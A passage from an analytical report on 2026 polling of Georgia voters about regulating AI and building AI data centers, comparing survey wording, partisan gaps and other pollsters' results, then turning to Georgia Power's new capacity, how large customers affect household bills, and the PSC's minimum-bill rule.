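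A bigger problem is that the April question may have been worded differently. The AJC repeats some questions from poll to poll, but its two May articles paraphrased this one in different ways. One described support for the federal government "writing rules around AI", and the other said voters thought the government "should do more to regulate AI". Neither mentioned companies regulating themselves, though the reporters may have left that out. If the April question didn't include that option, adding it in October could have widened the gap between the parties without any change in opinion, by giving Republicans wary of government an alternative and reminding Democrats how little they trust big companies.

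A real change in opinion is also plausible, because Trump's accord with the AI companies had made self-regulation the president's policy by the time of the October interviews. Some voters in both parties may have reacted to that. If so, Trump's endorsement moved only a small share of Republicans, since 61% of them still chose the alternative to self-regulation.

The gap between the parties probably widened somewhat between April and October, but the polls can't show by how much, or whether opinions changed at all. The university's April reports should at least show whether the wording was the same. Measuring a real shift would require a second poll that asks general-election voters the same question as in October.

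## Which AI rules voters support when the rules are spelled out

The AJC asked whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, but not which rules it should write. Other surveys that included Georgia asked about specific proposals, such as a federal agency for AI. Most of these proposals had more support than additional regulation did in the AJC's poll, and the parties differed much less.

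The most detailed polling comes from Common Ground in the Battlegrounds, a 2026 series by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC), which surveys people on policies that elected officials are considering. One of its partners is Voice of the People, a nonpartisan group that wants the public to have more influence over policy. PPC's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports the AI results from 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states, including Georgia, and 28 competitive congressional districts. PPC surveyed them from May 27 to June 25, before the summer's AI hacks became public.

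Each state had at least 600 respondents. They came from opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, while the AJC's pollsters draw respondents at random from a voter list. PPC's respondents also included adults who don't vote.

### What the respondents read

The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), has seven questions on AI, which follow 36 on other topics. Each describes a proposal in a sentence or two, and respondents say whether they favor or oppose it. They read no arguments for or against the proposals, and no question mentions a cost.

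Some of the wording favors the proposals. The questions on testing and auditing AI programs begin with the purpose, which is to make sure the programs follow regulations, protect data and "do not have unintended biases". Few people would object to that, but some might doubt that a government test could achieve it. The question about a federal agency combines four jobs: monitoring new programs, defining best practices, recommending policies and enforcing regulations. Someone who wants the first three but not the fourth has to accept or reject all four.

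The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) also chose proposals that it expected to do well. According to its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the proposals had already won support from both parties in earlier national surveys. The series can therefore show that agreement on these proposals extends to Georgia, but not that Republicans and Democrats agree on AI policy in general.

### Results in the battlegrounds

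PPC's summary gives the lowest and highest result among the 39 states and districts. Georgia's result for each proposal lies somewhere in between.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All adults in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a federal agency for AI | 76–89% | 66–85% | 75–83% |
| Make new AI programs that take critical decisions pass a government-designed test | 65–88% | 69–91% | 71–85% |
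| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 59–83% | 59–80% | 58–77% |
| Require labels on publicly distributed deepfakes | 84–95% | 80–93% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 71–93% | 76–90% | 77–88% |
| Work toward a treaty regulating large-scale AI | 70–89% | 63–85% | 70–84% |
| Work toward a treaty banning weapons that fire without a direct human command | 62–90% | 59–87% | 69–84% |

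"Critical decisions" here means decisions on matters such as health insurance claims, loan applications and hiring. The testing proposal therefore covers programs used to make decisions about people, and a respondent could favor it without wanting the government to test ChatGPT.

At least 66% of the Republicans in the Georgia sample favored a new federal agency. That is more than the 61% of Republicans who told the AJC that the government should do more, even though creating an agency is a bigger commitment than many other ways of doing more.

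Much of the width of these ranges is probably due to chance. A district sample of 400 people might contain about 160 Republicans. If exactly 75% of Republicans in every battleground favored the agency, the standard error for each sample would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 160), or 3.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 39 such results would typically be about 4.3 standard errors apart. That is about 15 points, or 19 with the design effect from Annenberg's survey, and the actual range was also 19 points. The share of Georgia's Republicans who favor the agency is therefore probably close to three-quarters.

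PPC also asked 2,509 adults nationwide about the proposals in February 2026. Democrats were only 6 points more likely than Republicans to favor the agency and 4 points more likely to favor testing, while Republicans were slightly more likely to favor both deepfake rules. The partisan gap in the AJC poll was 21 points. One reason may be that PPC asked about powers the government could receive, rather than whether it is doing enough now, so Republicans could support testing without criticizing Trump.

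People outside the two parties were less supportive. Labels for deepfakes were favored by 88% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans but only 86% of all adults, so support among everyone else must have been lower than in either party. The same was true of the campaign-ad ban and both treaties. PPC's claim of common ground between Democrats and Republicans doesn't cover this group.

Georgians had more reason than most to think about deepfakes after the fake video of Jon Ossoff and the other campaign uses of AI that spring. Of the two deepfake proposals, the labeling rule would allow a campaign to run such a video with a notice, while the ban would keep it out of campaign ads. Neither would necessarily affect some of the other uses The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described, such as polishing a candidate's biography or having AI hold conversations with voters.

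### Support after people hear both sides

For the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters read briefings and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. Six of the proposals closely match ones in the 2026 national survey, which did not show respondents any arguments.

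| Proposal | 2024, with arguments: all (Republicans / Democrats) | 2026, without arguments: all (Republicans / Democrats) |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 81% (76 / 88) | 78% (78 / 82) |
| Audits | 77% (74 / 82) | 74% (73 / 77) |
| Federal agency | 74% (68 / 81) | 80% (79 / 85) |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% (83 / 85) | 86% (89 / 88) |
| No deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% (83 / 86) | 82% (85 / 83) |
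| Autonomous weapons treaty | 81% (77 / 85) | 79% (81 / 82) |

Average support for the six rules was 80% in both 2024 and 2026. If the 2026 results came only from people saying yes to something they hadn't thought about, support should have been clearly lower in 2024.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which a random half of the respondents read the arguments. The two surveys were two years apart, and one covered registered voters while the other covered all adults. The 2024 weapons treaty also came with an international agency to enforce it. Arguments could have lowered support in 2024 by several points, and a later rise in worry about AI could have hidden the difference.

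The party figures changed more than the totals. On average, Democrats were 8 points more supportive than Republicans in 2024 but only 2 points more in 2026. The change from Biden to Trump may again explain this, if people are more willing to give the government new powers when their own party runs it. The biggest change was on the federal agency, where Republican support rose by 11 points.

PPC repeated part of the exercise in the summer of 2025 with 1,202 adults. It asked how convincing they found arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make important decisions. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for regulation convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against it. The arguments against included the claims that "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and that companies can deal with risks faster than the government (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

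*UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reports that 79% favored testing and 78% favored audits after reading arguments. Both figures are slightly higher than those from 2026, when respondents read no arguments, so naming slower innovation as a drawback did not visibly reduce support.

The weapons treaty is a harder test because its drawback is military. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the arguments against it convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Support among respondents given arguments was 74%, 5 points lower than in 2026 without arguments. But support in 2024, also with arguments, was 81%, so it isn't clear that the arguments caused the difference.

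These costs were fairly vague. People learned that innovation might suffer, but not that a hospital might wait an extra year for a useful program, or how much a new agency would cost taxpayers. The Program for Public Consultation does include prices for some policies. In October 2024, it asked 626 adults in Georgia about spending another $24 billion to give more people housing vouchers, which help cover rent. Even at that price, 72% supported the idea, including 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. A federal AI agency might divide the parties in a similar way if the question included its budget.

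### Guardrails or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result, with 81% of likely voters preferring "regulatory guardrails" on AI and 6% favoring no regulation. The institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters online from February 2 to 8 in Georgia and seven other states with competitive Senate races.

The institute supports AI regulation. It describes its mission as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its sister organization, the AI Policy Network, lobbies for policies that serve this goal. The institute's position doesn't make the figures false, but it does give the institute a reason to choose favorable questions and publicize the most favorable answers.

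If voters heard the wording in the institute's summary, the choice was easy. The word "guardrails" suggests safety without delay, and politicians with quite different plans can all support them. Rick Jackson, for example, wanted guardrails for data centers but not a statewide pause. "No regulation" is an extreme position, so even a voter who wanted only a rule against impersonation would have to choose guardrails.

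The AJC poll offered self-regulation as the alternative, which is milder than no regulation because companies would still have some rules. An estimated 22% of its respondents chose self-regulation, more than three times the share that chose no regulation in the institute's survey. The populations and methods differ, but much of that gap probably comes from the different alternatives offered.

A large majority of Georgia's voters almost certainly preferred guardrails to nothing, although the institute's 81% is for all eight states together. If an eighth of the sample was from Georgia, that is about 500 people, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Georgia could be well below the average. But for support in the Georgia sample to be under 50%, the average in the other seven states would have to be above 85%, which is unlikely because the institute got the same 81% in a separate survey of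 ten toss-up House districts.

### Safety, speed and China

The AJC's question did not mention that regulation can slow AI development, which could lose the United States jobs, new products or its lead over China. A national AP-NORC poll released on October 8, the day after the AJC's interviews began, asked about several government goals for AI separately. According to KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

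Respondents could call every goal important, so their answers show the order of their priorities but not what they would give up. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, which suggests that Republican support would weaken first if a bill seemed to threaten either.

The same poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. In both parties, fewer people were worried about the speed than about human control. Many Republicans apparently want AI to keep developing at its current pace and also want the government to keep it in check. Labeling deepfakes would suit these Republicans because it would hardly slow anyone down, but a mandatory test before release might not suit them.

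Industry surveys focus more on China. TechNet, which represents technology companies, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of more than 1,000 registered voters in June 2025. RCR Wireless reported that most were concerned about China overtaking the United States in AI. Voters with that concern can still want regulation. The AI Policy Institute also reported strong support for keeping AI "out of the hands of enemies", which would require rules on who can buy or copy the technology.

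The public may also be less familiar with the argument about China than politicians are. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China over the next ten years, while 43% expected a negative effect and 30% weren't sure. A "negative" effect could mean that the US falls behind or that the rivalry gets worse, but either way, few people seem to think AI will help the country win.

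### Federal or state rules

The best evidence on whether Georgians want the federal government or the states to regulate AI comes from a national survey, because the AJC, PPC and the AI Policy Institute did not ask them to choose. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults who should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% said the federal government, 15% said state governments and 33% weren't sure.

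| | Federal government | State governments | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Independents | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| Republicans | 47% | 15% | 37% |

Republicans supported state leadership no more than Democrats did, despite their party's traditional support for states' rights, but they were less sure about the federal government.

In TechNet's poll, too, voters preferred a national framework to rules led by the states. Many technology companies want federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because a single set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. But voters can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state laws. Someone could choose the federal government in Annenberg's poll and still want to keep Georgia's new law on how health insurers use AI. The Fox News poll from May, which let people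 rate each level of government separately, suggests that many would, since 39% gave the states a great deal of responsibility, compared with only 15% who chose the states when they had to pick one level.

### How well informed the support is

Skeptics can point out that most people have never had to think about what an AI audit is. In Annenberg's June and July survey, only 43% had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, and 24% had heard little or nothing. That a third were unsure about federal and state leadership suggests many people have a view on whether to regulate AI but not on how.

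Skeptics can also point to PPC's 2025 survey, in which at least 59% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making programs convincing and at least 77% found each argument in favor convincing. Those figures add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Some of them had presumably weighed a real trade-off, but others may have agreed with whatever argument they were shown.

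However, people who know more about AI don't seem to want much less regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. That 8-point difference is within the margin of error, adjusted for weighting. Pew's survey of AI experts is a better test. When asked whether they worried more about the government going too far or not far enough, 56% of the experts said not far enough, compared with about six in ten of the public, according to RCR Wireless. The experts could be wrong, but their responses make it hard to attribute support for regulation to ignorance about AI.

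Opinions also seem to be fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between their two answers on AI's future impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.66 for how often they used AI, a question about their own behavior. The first figure should have been much lower if people had been making up their opinions on the spot. The share of the full sample saying the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error.

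The support might be less stable during a fight over an actual bill. Respondents to PPC's 2024 and 2025 surveys read arguments for both sides in a calm setting, without either side spending money to frighten them. Party leaders could also change minds. In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation. PPC began its survey soon afterward, and 84% of Republicans still favored testing AI programs before use. But many of them had probably never heard of the plan, and nobody had told them that supporting testing meant opposing the president.

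## What voters were asked about data centers, and how they answered

The AJC also asked likely voters about building more data centers for AI, and 61% opposed it. *A.M. ATL* (2026), the AJC's morning newsletter, said the question was about more data centers "in Georgia". The main story doesn't mention a location, and neither quotes the question's wording. The newsletter is probably right, though a writer at a Georgia newspaper could have added the state out of habit. The location matters because people tend to be more opposed the closer a data center would be to their home.

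Opposition was 47% among Republicans and 79% among Democrats. These figures combine people who "somewhat" and "strongly" opposed construction. The AJC's stories don't include separate figures for those two answers, or the shares in favor or undecided. At most 39% of all voters can have been in favor. About 5% answered "don't know" to a question about police surveillance cameras, and if a similar share were undecided about data centers, about 34% would be in favor of building more.

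The missing split between "somewhat" and "strongly" would help show how firm the opposition is. A voter who is somewhat opposed might accept a data center that pays for its own power lines, while a strong opponent might reject any data center. In a national survey covered by TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), only 4% strongly supported new data centers in their communities.

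The AJC's stories don't give a figure for independents either, but the same calculation as for regulation gives an estimate (*x*):

0.336 × 47 + 0.309 × 79 + 0.356 × *x* = 61

An estimated 58% of independents opposed more data centers. The estimate would be 54% if no Republicans or Democrats crossed over in the governor's race, and just under 60% if 5% of each party did. A majority of independents therefore probably opposed more data centers, and they were again closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

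### What the Republican figure leaves open

Among Republicans, 47% opposed construction, but the other 53% includes both supporters and undecided respondents, so it isn't clear which side was larger. If more than 6% were undecided, opponents outnumbered supporters. If only 5% were undecided, as on the camera question, supporters led 48% to 47%. The margin of error for Republicans is at least 5 points, so even the full results might not show which side was larger.

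Other polls show that opposition in the mid-40s can be larger or smaller than support. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in a June poll of Texas voters, 44% of Republicans opposed data centers in their community and 42% were in favor. In early September, The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters nationwide about building data centers for AI in the United States. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 47% of Trump voters were opposed, the same share as among Georgia's Republicans, but 49% were in favor.

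### The reasons opponents gave

Opponents in the AJC poll most often named the environmental impact, water and electricity consumption, and the quality of life of people living nearby. The newsletter put these reasons in quotation marks, which suggests that they were set categories. Interviewers may have read out a list, or let people answer freely and then picked the closest category. A list can remind people of problems they hadn't considered, and it makes reasons that aren't on it look rare. The AJC's stories don't give percentages for the reasons, so it is unclear how far ahead of the others these three were.

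The most notable omission is the cost of electricity. Voters who named electricity consumption might have been thinking of their own bills, blackouts or pollution from power plants. After the election, Brionté McCorkle, who heads the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that dislike of data centers really reflected worries about affordability.

AARP reported that 75% of likely Georgia voters aged 50 and older in its July survey were concerned that expanding AI data centers would raise their electric bills, which gives some support to McCorkle's view. However, the questionnaire that AARP (2026) published has no such question, and its only result of 75% "concerned" is for a question about not having enough saved for retirement.

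The mistake is probably in the questionnaire. It shows 57% as "very concerned", which would be strange if the question were about retirement savings, since only 20% of the same group were very worried about their personal finances. But without the correct question text, nobody can check whether the wording encouraged people to worry.

The survey has a clearer result on who should pay. Among voters aged 50 and older, 85% agreed that state policymakers should work to keep residential customers from paying the costs of serving new large data centers, and 71% agreed strongly. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to raise agreement, and few people would volunteer to pay more. Still, the agreement must have crossed party lines. Republicans were 45% of this age group, so at least two-thirds of them agreed, even if everyone who didn't agree was a Republican.

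Voters can worry about data centers raising their bills even if other rising prices concern them more. When AARP asked voters of all ages which two kinds of rising prices concerned them most, 19% named utilities such as electricity, compared with 49% for groceries. Only 5% chose the environment as one of the two issues that mattered most to their vote, so opponents who cited "environmental impact" may have meant a local river or the air near a site more than climate change.

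National polls suggest that the worries are about equally common. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that 54% of the 10,548 adults Pew surveyed in July and August said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, 50% said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, and 49% said they were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby. McCorkle's explanation is probably right for some voters, but the evidence doesn't show that affordability is the reason for most of the opposition.

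In the Times/Siena poll, 32% named water use or the environment as their biggest worry, and 21% named the effect on communities and local resources. Another 18% expressed a general distrust or dislike of AI, which isn't among the AJC's reasons and wouldn't be resolved by making data centers quieter or reducing their water use.

### Why the parties were further apart than on regulation

The parties were 32 points apart on data centers and 21 points apart on regulating AI. Democrats were about as likely to oppose more data centers as to want more AI regulation, but among Republicans, opposition to data centers was 14 points lower than support for regulation. At least 14% of Republicans must therefore have wanted more AI regulation without opposing more data centers.

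Chance may account for some of the 11-point difference between the two gaps, which is within its margin of error after weighting. But there are also several reasons to expect a wider gap on data centers.

One possible explanation for the partisan gap in opposition to data centers is concern about the environment. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reported a September AP-NORC poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats but only about 4 in 10 Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact. Because many opponents of data centers cite the environment, that difference of roughly 25 points would naturally produce a large gap in opposition. It would matter less for regulation, since people also want rules on AI because of deepfakes, hacking or their children's safety.

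The governor's race seems to explain much less. If the candidates' disagreement over a statewide pause had done much to divide Georgians, the partisan gap should have been much wider in Georgia than nationally. In the Times/Siena poll, 75% of Democrats nationally opposed construction, 28 points more than Republicans. Georgia's gap was only 4 points wider, a difference that chance could easily produce.

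Donald Trump's influence is harder to judge because it was national. According to TechRadar, he has accused communities that refuse data centers of choosing poverty. But he had endorsed self-regulation by AI companies shortly before the AJC's interviews. His views can explain the wider gap only if Republicans followed him more closely on construction than on regulation. That is possible, since he had supported data centers since before the accord existed.

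Republicans became more critical of data centers despite his support. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who said data centers harm the quality of life nearby rose from 24% in January to 42% in the summer. Prominent Republicans also disagreed about data centers. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott imposed a statewide moratorium on their construction.

The AJC's wording may also matter, because it apparently asked about Georgia as a whole, and Republicans often support data centers in general but not near their own homes. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a national survey from April, found that 47% to 52% of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, but 53% to 55% opposed building them locally. Among Democrats, 73% to 76% opposed building them locally, so the party gap in local opposition was around 20 points, similar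 to the AJC's gap on regulation.

Pew found an even smaller gap, of 14 points. In its summer survey, 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. If the AJC had asked about voters' own communities in October, the parties might have been no further apart than they were on regulation. That is uncertain, though, because Change Research's earlier results, from December 2025, showed a 23-point gap in support for both national and local construction.

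The environment and the question's wording are the best-supported explanations, and they complement each other. Noise, traffic and bills bother people in both parties when a data center is nearby. When the question is about data centers in general, other considerations matter more, such as the environment for Democrats, and growth and competition with China for many Republicans.

### How other pollsters asked Georgians

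Other polls of Georgians in 2026 asked about different aspects of data centers. The earliest was Emerson College Polling's *Collins Leads GOP Senate Primary; Lance Bottoms ahead in Democratic Governor Primary*, an online survey of 1,000 likely voters. Of those surveyed, 47% opposed building data centers in or near their community, 31% supported it, and 22% took neither side.

In its April polls of primary voters, the AJC asked about building data centers in voters' own communities. Majorities of Republicans and Democrats disapproved, the newspaper later reported (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The same article cited the polling firm Cygnal's figure that just 23% of likely Georgia voters had a favorable view of data centers.

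| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College Polling | February 28 to March 2 | Likely voters | Data centers in or near their community | 47% opposed, 31% in favor |
| AJC | April 18 to 29 | Likely primary voters, in a separate poll for each party | Data centers in their community | Majorities in both parties disapproved |
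| AARP | July 13 to 16 | Likely voters aged 50 and older | AI data centers raising their electric bills | 75% concerned |
| Cygnal | Not reported | Likely voters | General opinion of data centers | 23% favorable |
| AJC | October 7 to 15 | Likely voters | More data centers for AI, apparently anywhere in Georgia | 61% opposed |

AARP's 75% and the AJC's 61% don't show that opposition fell between July and October, because a voter can worry about bills and still want data centers if someone else pays for the power. AARP's figure also covers only older voters, who may be less opposed to construction than younger ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reported an August poll in which 83% of likely Pennsylvania voters under 30 opposed data centers, with lower opposition in older groups.

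Cygnal found that 23% had a favorable view of data centers. The other 77% includes people with no opinion as well as those with an unfavorable one. The share who would allow more construction could also be higher than 23%. Julie Durham, for example, who called data centers "necessary evils", might well rate them unfavorably and still accept that Georgia needs some.

Some voters also oppose data centers without wanting to ban them. In the Times/Siena poll, 61% of voters opposed building data centers for AI, but only 38% supported a total ban on further construction, so at least 23% opposed construction but did not support a ban. Many of them may want limits, which 56% of all voters supported. The AJC's 61% probably includes similar voters, so it shouldn't be read as support for a permanent ban, or necessarily even for Bottoms's pause.

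### Whether opposition grew or the question changed

Opposition to data centers in Georgia was 47% in Emerson's earlier poll and 61% in the AJC's October poll. No pollster in the table asked Georgians the same question twice, so the 14-point difference could come from a change in opinion, different wording, or how each pollster treated people who were unsure.

Unsure voters may account for most of the rise in opposition. In Emerson's poll, 78% of respondents took a side and 47% were opposed, so opposition among those who took a side was 60%. If 5% were undecided in the AJC's poll, where 61% were opposed, the comparable figure was 64%, a rise of only 4 points. If 9% were undecided, as on the AJC's 2024 question about Israel, it was 67%, a rise of 7 points. Emerson's respondents answered online, where it is usually easier to say you have no view than on the phone with an interviewer. Some people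 may also have made up their minds between March and October, which would be a real change.

National polls that repeated the same question show that opinion of data centers became more negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of Americans opposed to a data center in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Their views on regulating AI hardly changed over the same months, so people were not just becoming more negative about AI in general.

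Pew's surveys also found growing criticism of data centers. Between January and the summer, the share of Americans who said data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose by 15 points, and the share who said they hurt the quality of life nearby rose by 19. The share who had heard a lot about data centers rose from 25% to 35%, so some of the new critics may not have had an opinion before.

The change in wording should have had the opposite effect. An October poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about new data centers in the country and in their own communities. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, about two-thirds opposed them nationally, and even more opposed them locally. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compared three pollsters' questions and found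 that support fell as the wording moved from "in their area" to "in their community" to within 10 miles of home. The ABC poll is better evidence because it asked the same people both questions.

Emerson asked about voters' own communities, while the AJC apparently asked about the whole state. If opinion had stayed the same, the AJC should have found somewhat less opposition among people who took a side, but it found more. Opposition in Georgia therefore probably grew between March and October. The figures are consistent with a 12-point rise like the national one, or with a considerably smaller one.

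The AJC's own polls show the effect of wording among Republicans more clearly. In April, a majority of Republican primary voters disapproved of data centers in their communities. In October, only 47% of Georgia's Republicans opposed more construction. They are unlikely to have become more favorable, since Republicans nationally had grown more critical in the preceding months. A better explanation is that the question changed from "your community" to Georgia as a whole. However, the April poll included only primary voters, and if their majority was narrow, chance could also explain the difference.

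### Whether Georgia is unusual

Georgia's results in October were almost the same as the country's a month earlier.

| | Georgia, AJC, October | United States, Times/Siena, September |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters opposed | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans opposed | 47% | 47% |
| Democrats opposed | 79% | 75% |
| Independents opposed | about 58% (estimate) | 60% |

The exact match is partly luck. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points, or 5 after accounting for weighting, so Georgians could be slightly more or less opposed than other Americans. The polls may also define party groups differently, since TechRadar describes the national poll's Republicans as people who voted for Trump in 2024. The questions also covered different areas, and a question about Georgia should produce a little more opposition than one about the United States.

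The Times/Siena poll is better than Emerson's polls for comparing Georgia with the country, because its interviews took place only about a month before the AJC's. Emerson's national survey in December 2025 found 42% against data centers, 5 points fewer than its Georgia survey. But Emerson interviewed the Georgians more than two months later, while opposition was rising nationally, so the gap may not mean that Georgians are more opposed.

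Opposition was about the same in Pennsylvania, where developers have proposed more than 100 data centers. Six in ten likely voters there opposed building data centers in the United States, although just over half of Republicans favored it.

Metro Atlanta leads the country in building data centers, so Georgians might be expected to oppose them more than they do. Living near so many may anger some people and convince others that they are tolerable or good for local budgets. Many Georgians also live far from any construction site and may get their impressions from the same national news as people in other states. The AJC's stories don't separate voters who live near a data center from those who don't, so the poll can't show whether living near one changes people's minds.

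## What data centers do to power bills, water and tax revenue in Georgia

Opponents of data centers in the AJC poll were mostly worried about the effects on the environment, water, electricity and people living nearby. Lost tax revenue wasn't among their main concerns, though it is the cost that Georgia has documented best. The effect on power bills is harder to judge because most of it hasn't happened yet, and households are unlikely to pay for the newest power plants before 2029.

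### The size of the industry

CBRE, a real estate firm that tracks data centers, measures their size by the power they can supply to computers, in megawatts (MW), rather than by floor space. Citing CBRE data, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that metro Atlanta rose from the sixth-largest market in 2022 to the second-largest in the world by 2025. The 2022 rank was among American markets only, according to an earlier story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

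Atlanta had 1,465 MW of data center capacity in early 2026, behind Northern Virginia's 4,182 MW but ahead of London's 1,338 MW, according to CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026). The ranking covers only 16 markets, none of them in mainland China, so calling Atlanta the second-largest market in the world is a slight overstatement. By the middle of 2026, Atlanta had 1,803 MW, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Developers were building another 2,882 MW there, more than in any other North American market.

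Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, is a private monopoly with 2.7 million customers. In 2022 it estimated that it would need 400 MW of additional generation over seven years. It raised the estimate to 6,600 MW a year later and to 8,500 MW by 2025, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC)'s *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). The PSC is the elected body that sets Georgia Power's rates and approves its power plants.

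On December 19, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW, equal to about 45% of the 22,000 MW it already had. The gas-fired plants listed in the PSC's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* add up to about 5,800 MW, and batteries make up nearly all the rest. AP (2025) reported that construction will cost $16.3 billion, but PSC staff expect customers to pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's profit.

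### How a large customer changes a household's bill

Some of a utility's costs, such as fuel, rise with every kilowatt-hour (kWh) it sells, while others are fixed. Georgia Power has to pay off a power plant or transmission line whether or not anyone uses it, and it recovers the money from its customers.

A large data center may require new power plants and lines, which add to the electric system's fixed costs. It also buys a lot of electricity, and part of what it pays goes toward fixed costs. If that part is larger than the costs it added, the surplus helps pay for the existing system and other customers' bills fall. If it is smaller, other customers have to make up the difference.

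The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh. Each kWh then has to bring in 10 cents for fixed costs, and a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $100 toward them. The utility now builds plants for data centers that plan to use another 5 billion kWh, which adds $400 million a year. The household's monthly share becomes:

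1,000 × ($1,000 million + $400 million − data centers' payments) / 10,000 million

| Illustrative case | Data centers pay toward fixed costs | Household's monthly share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the demand arrives, at 9 cents per kWh | $450 million | $95.00 | −$5.00 |
| All the demand arrives, at 7 cents per kWh | $350 million | $105.00 | +$5.00 |
| Half the demand arrives, at 9 cents per kWh | $225 million | $117.50 | +$17.50 |

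At a price of 8 cents, the household would neither gain nor lose. At 9 cents, it gains only if at least 89% of the expected demand arrives. Because that price is only slightly above the cost of the new plants, the household could lose more from missing demand than it could gain if all the expected demand arrived. A real utility could reduce the loss by canceling plants early or selling the spare power.

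Either side's prediction for Georgia could therefore come true. Georgia Power and the PSC say large users will pay more than it costs to serve them. Critics say households will have to cover the costs if the expected demand doesn't materialize.

Near-term demand appears strong. Only 1% of Atlanta's data center space was vacant in early 2026, and tenants had already leased about 80% of what developers were building in the top four US markets. Longer-term forecasts depend on projects that may never be built. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, counted 63 active data centers in the state, 35 under construction and 249 that developers had only announced. It warned that many announcements are expressions of interest rather than commitments.

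### The rule for very large customers

In January 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) approved a rule meant to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. It applies to new Georgia Power customers that expect to use at least 100 MW on one tract of land or adjoining tracts. Georgia Power can require them to sign contracts of up to 15 years instead of 5 (PSC, 2025), and says it can also ask for upfront payments and financial guarantees.

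The main protection is a minimum bill. In each billing period, the customer pays the normal rate for its electricity or the minimum, whichever is higher. A customer that leaves early still owes the minimum for the rest of the contract, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*. If the data centers in the example had signed contracts with a combined minimum of $400 million, they could use half the expected electricity and the household would still pay $100. But the minimum applies only to customers that have signed contracts, so it brings in no money if an expected data center never signs one.

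The minimums also have to be high enough. When the PSC approved the contract terms in April 2025, its staff found the general method reasonable but had no calculation they could reproduce. They said they couldn't tell whether the minimums would be adequate until they saw the amounts in actual contracts. Staff get 30 days to object to each contract before Georgia Power signs it. If they object, the contract still goes through unless the commissioners act within another 30 days.

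Some data centers will be too small for the rule to apply. Justice and Shepherd projected that the average one in Georgia would be rated at about 68 MW by 2030, although buildings on the same campus count together. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted at the time that the rule also left the normal rates for data centers unchanged. Because the rule isn't part of state law, a future commission could weaken or strengthen it without the legislature.

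The rule on Georgia Power's contracts doesn't cover electric membership cooperatives, which are customer-owned utilities that the PSC doesn't regulate. In 2025 CBRE described them as increasingly competitive suppliers that had recently won data center contracts. Members depend on their cooperative to write similar protections into its own contracts. Members may also have more at stake than Georgia Power's customers, because a cooperative has far fewer households to share the cost if a large customer leaves.

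### The $20 warning and the $8.50 promise

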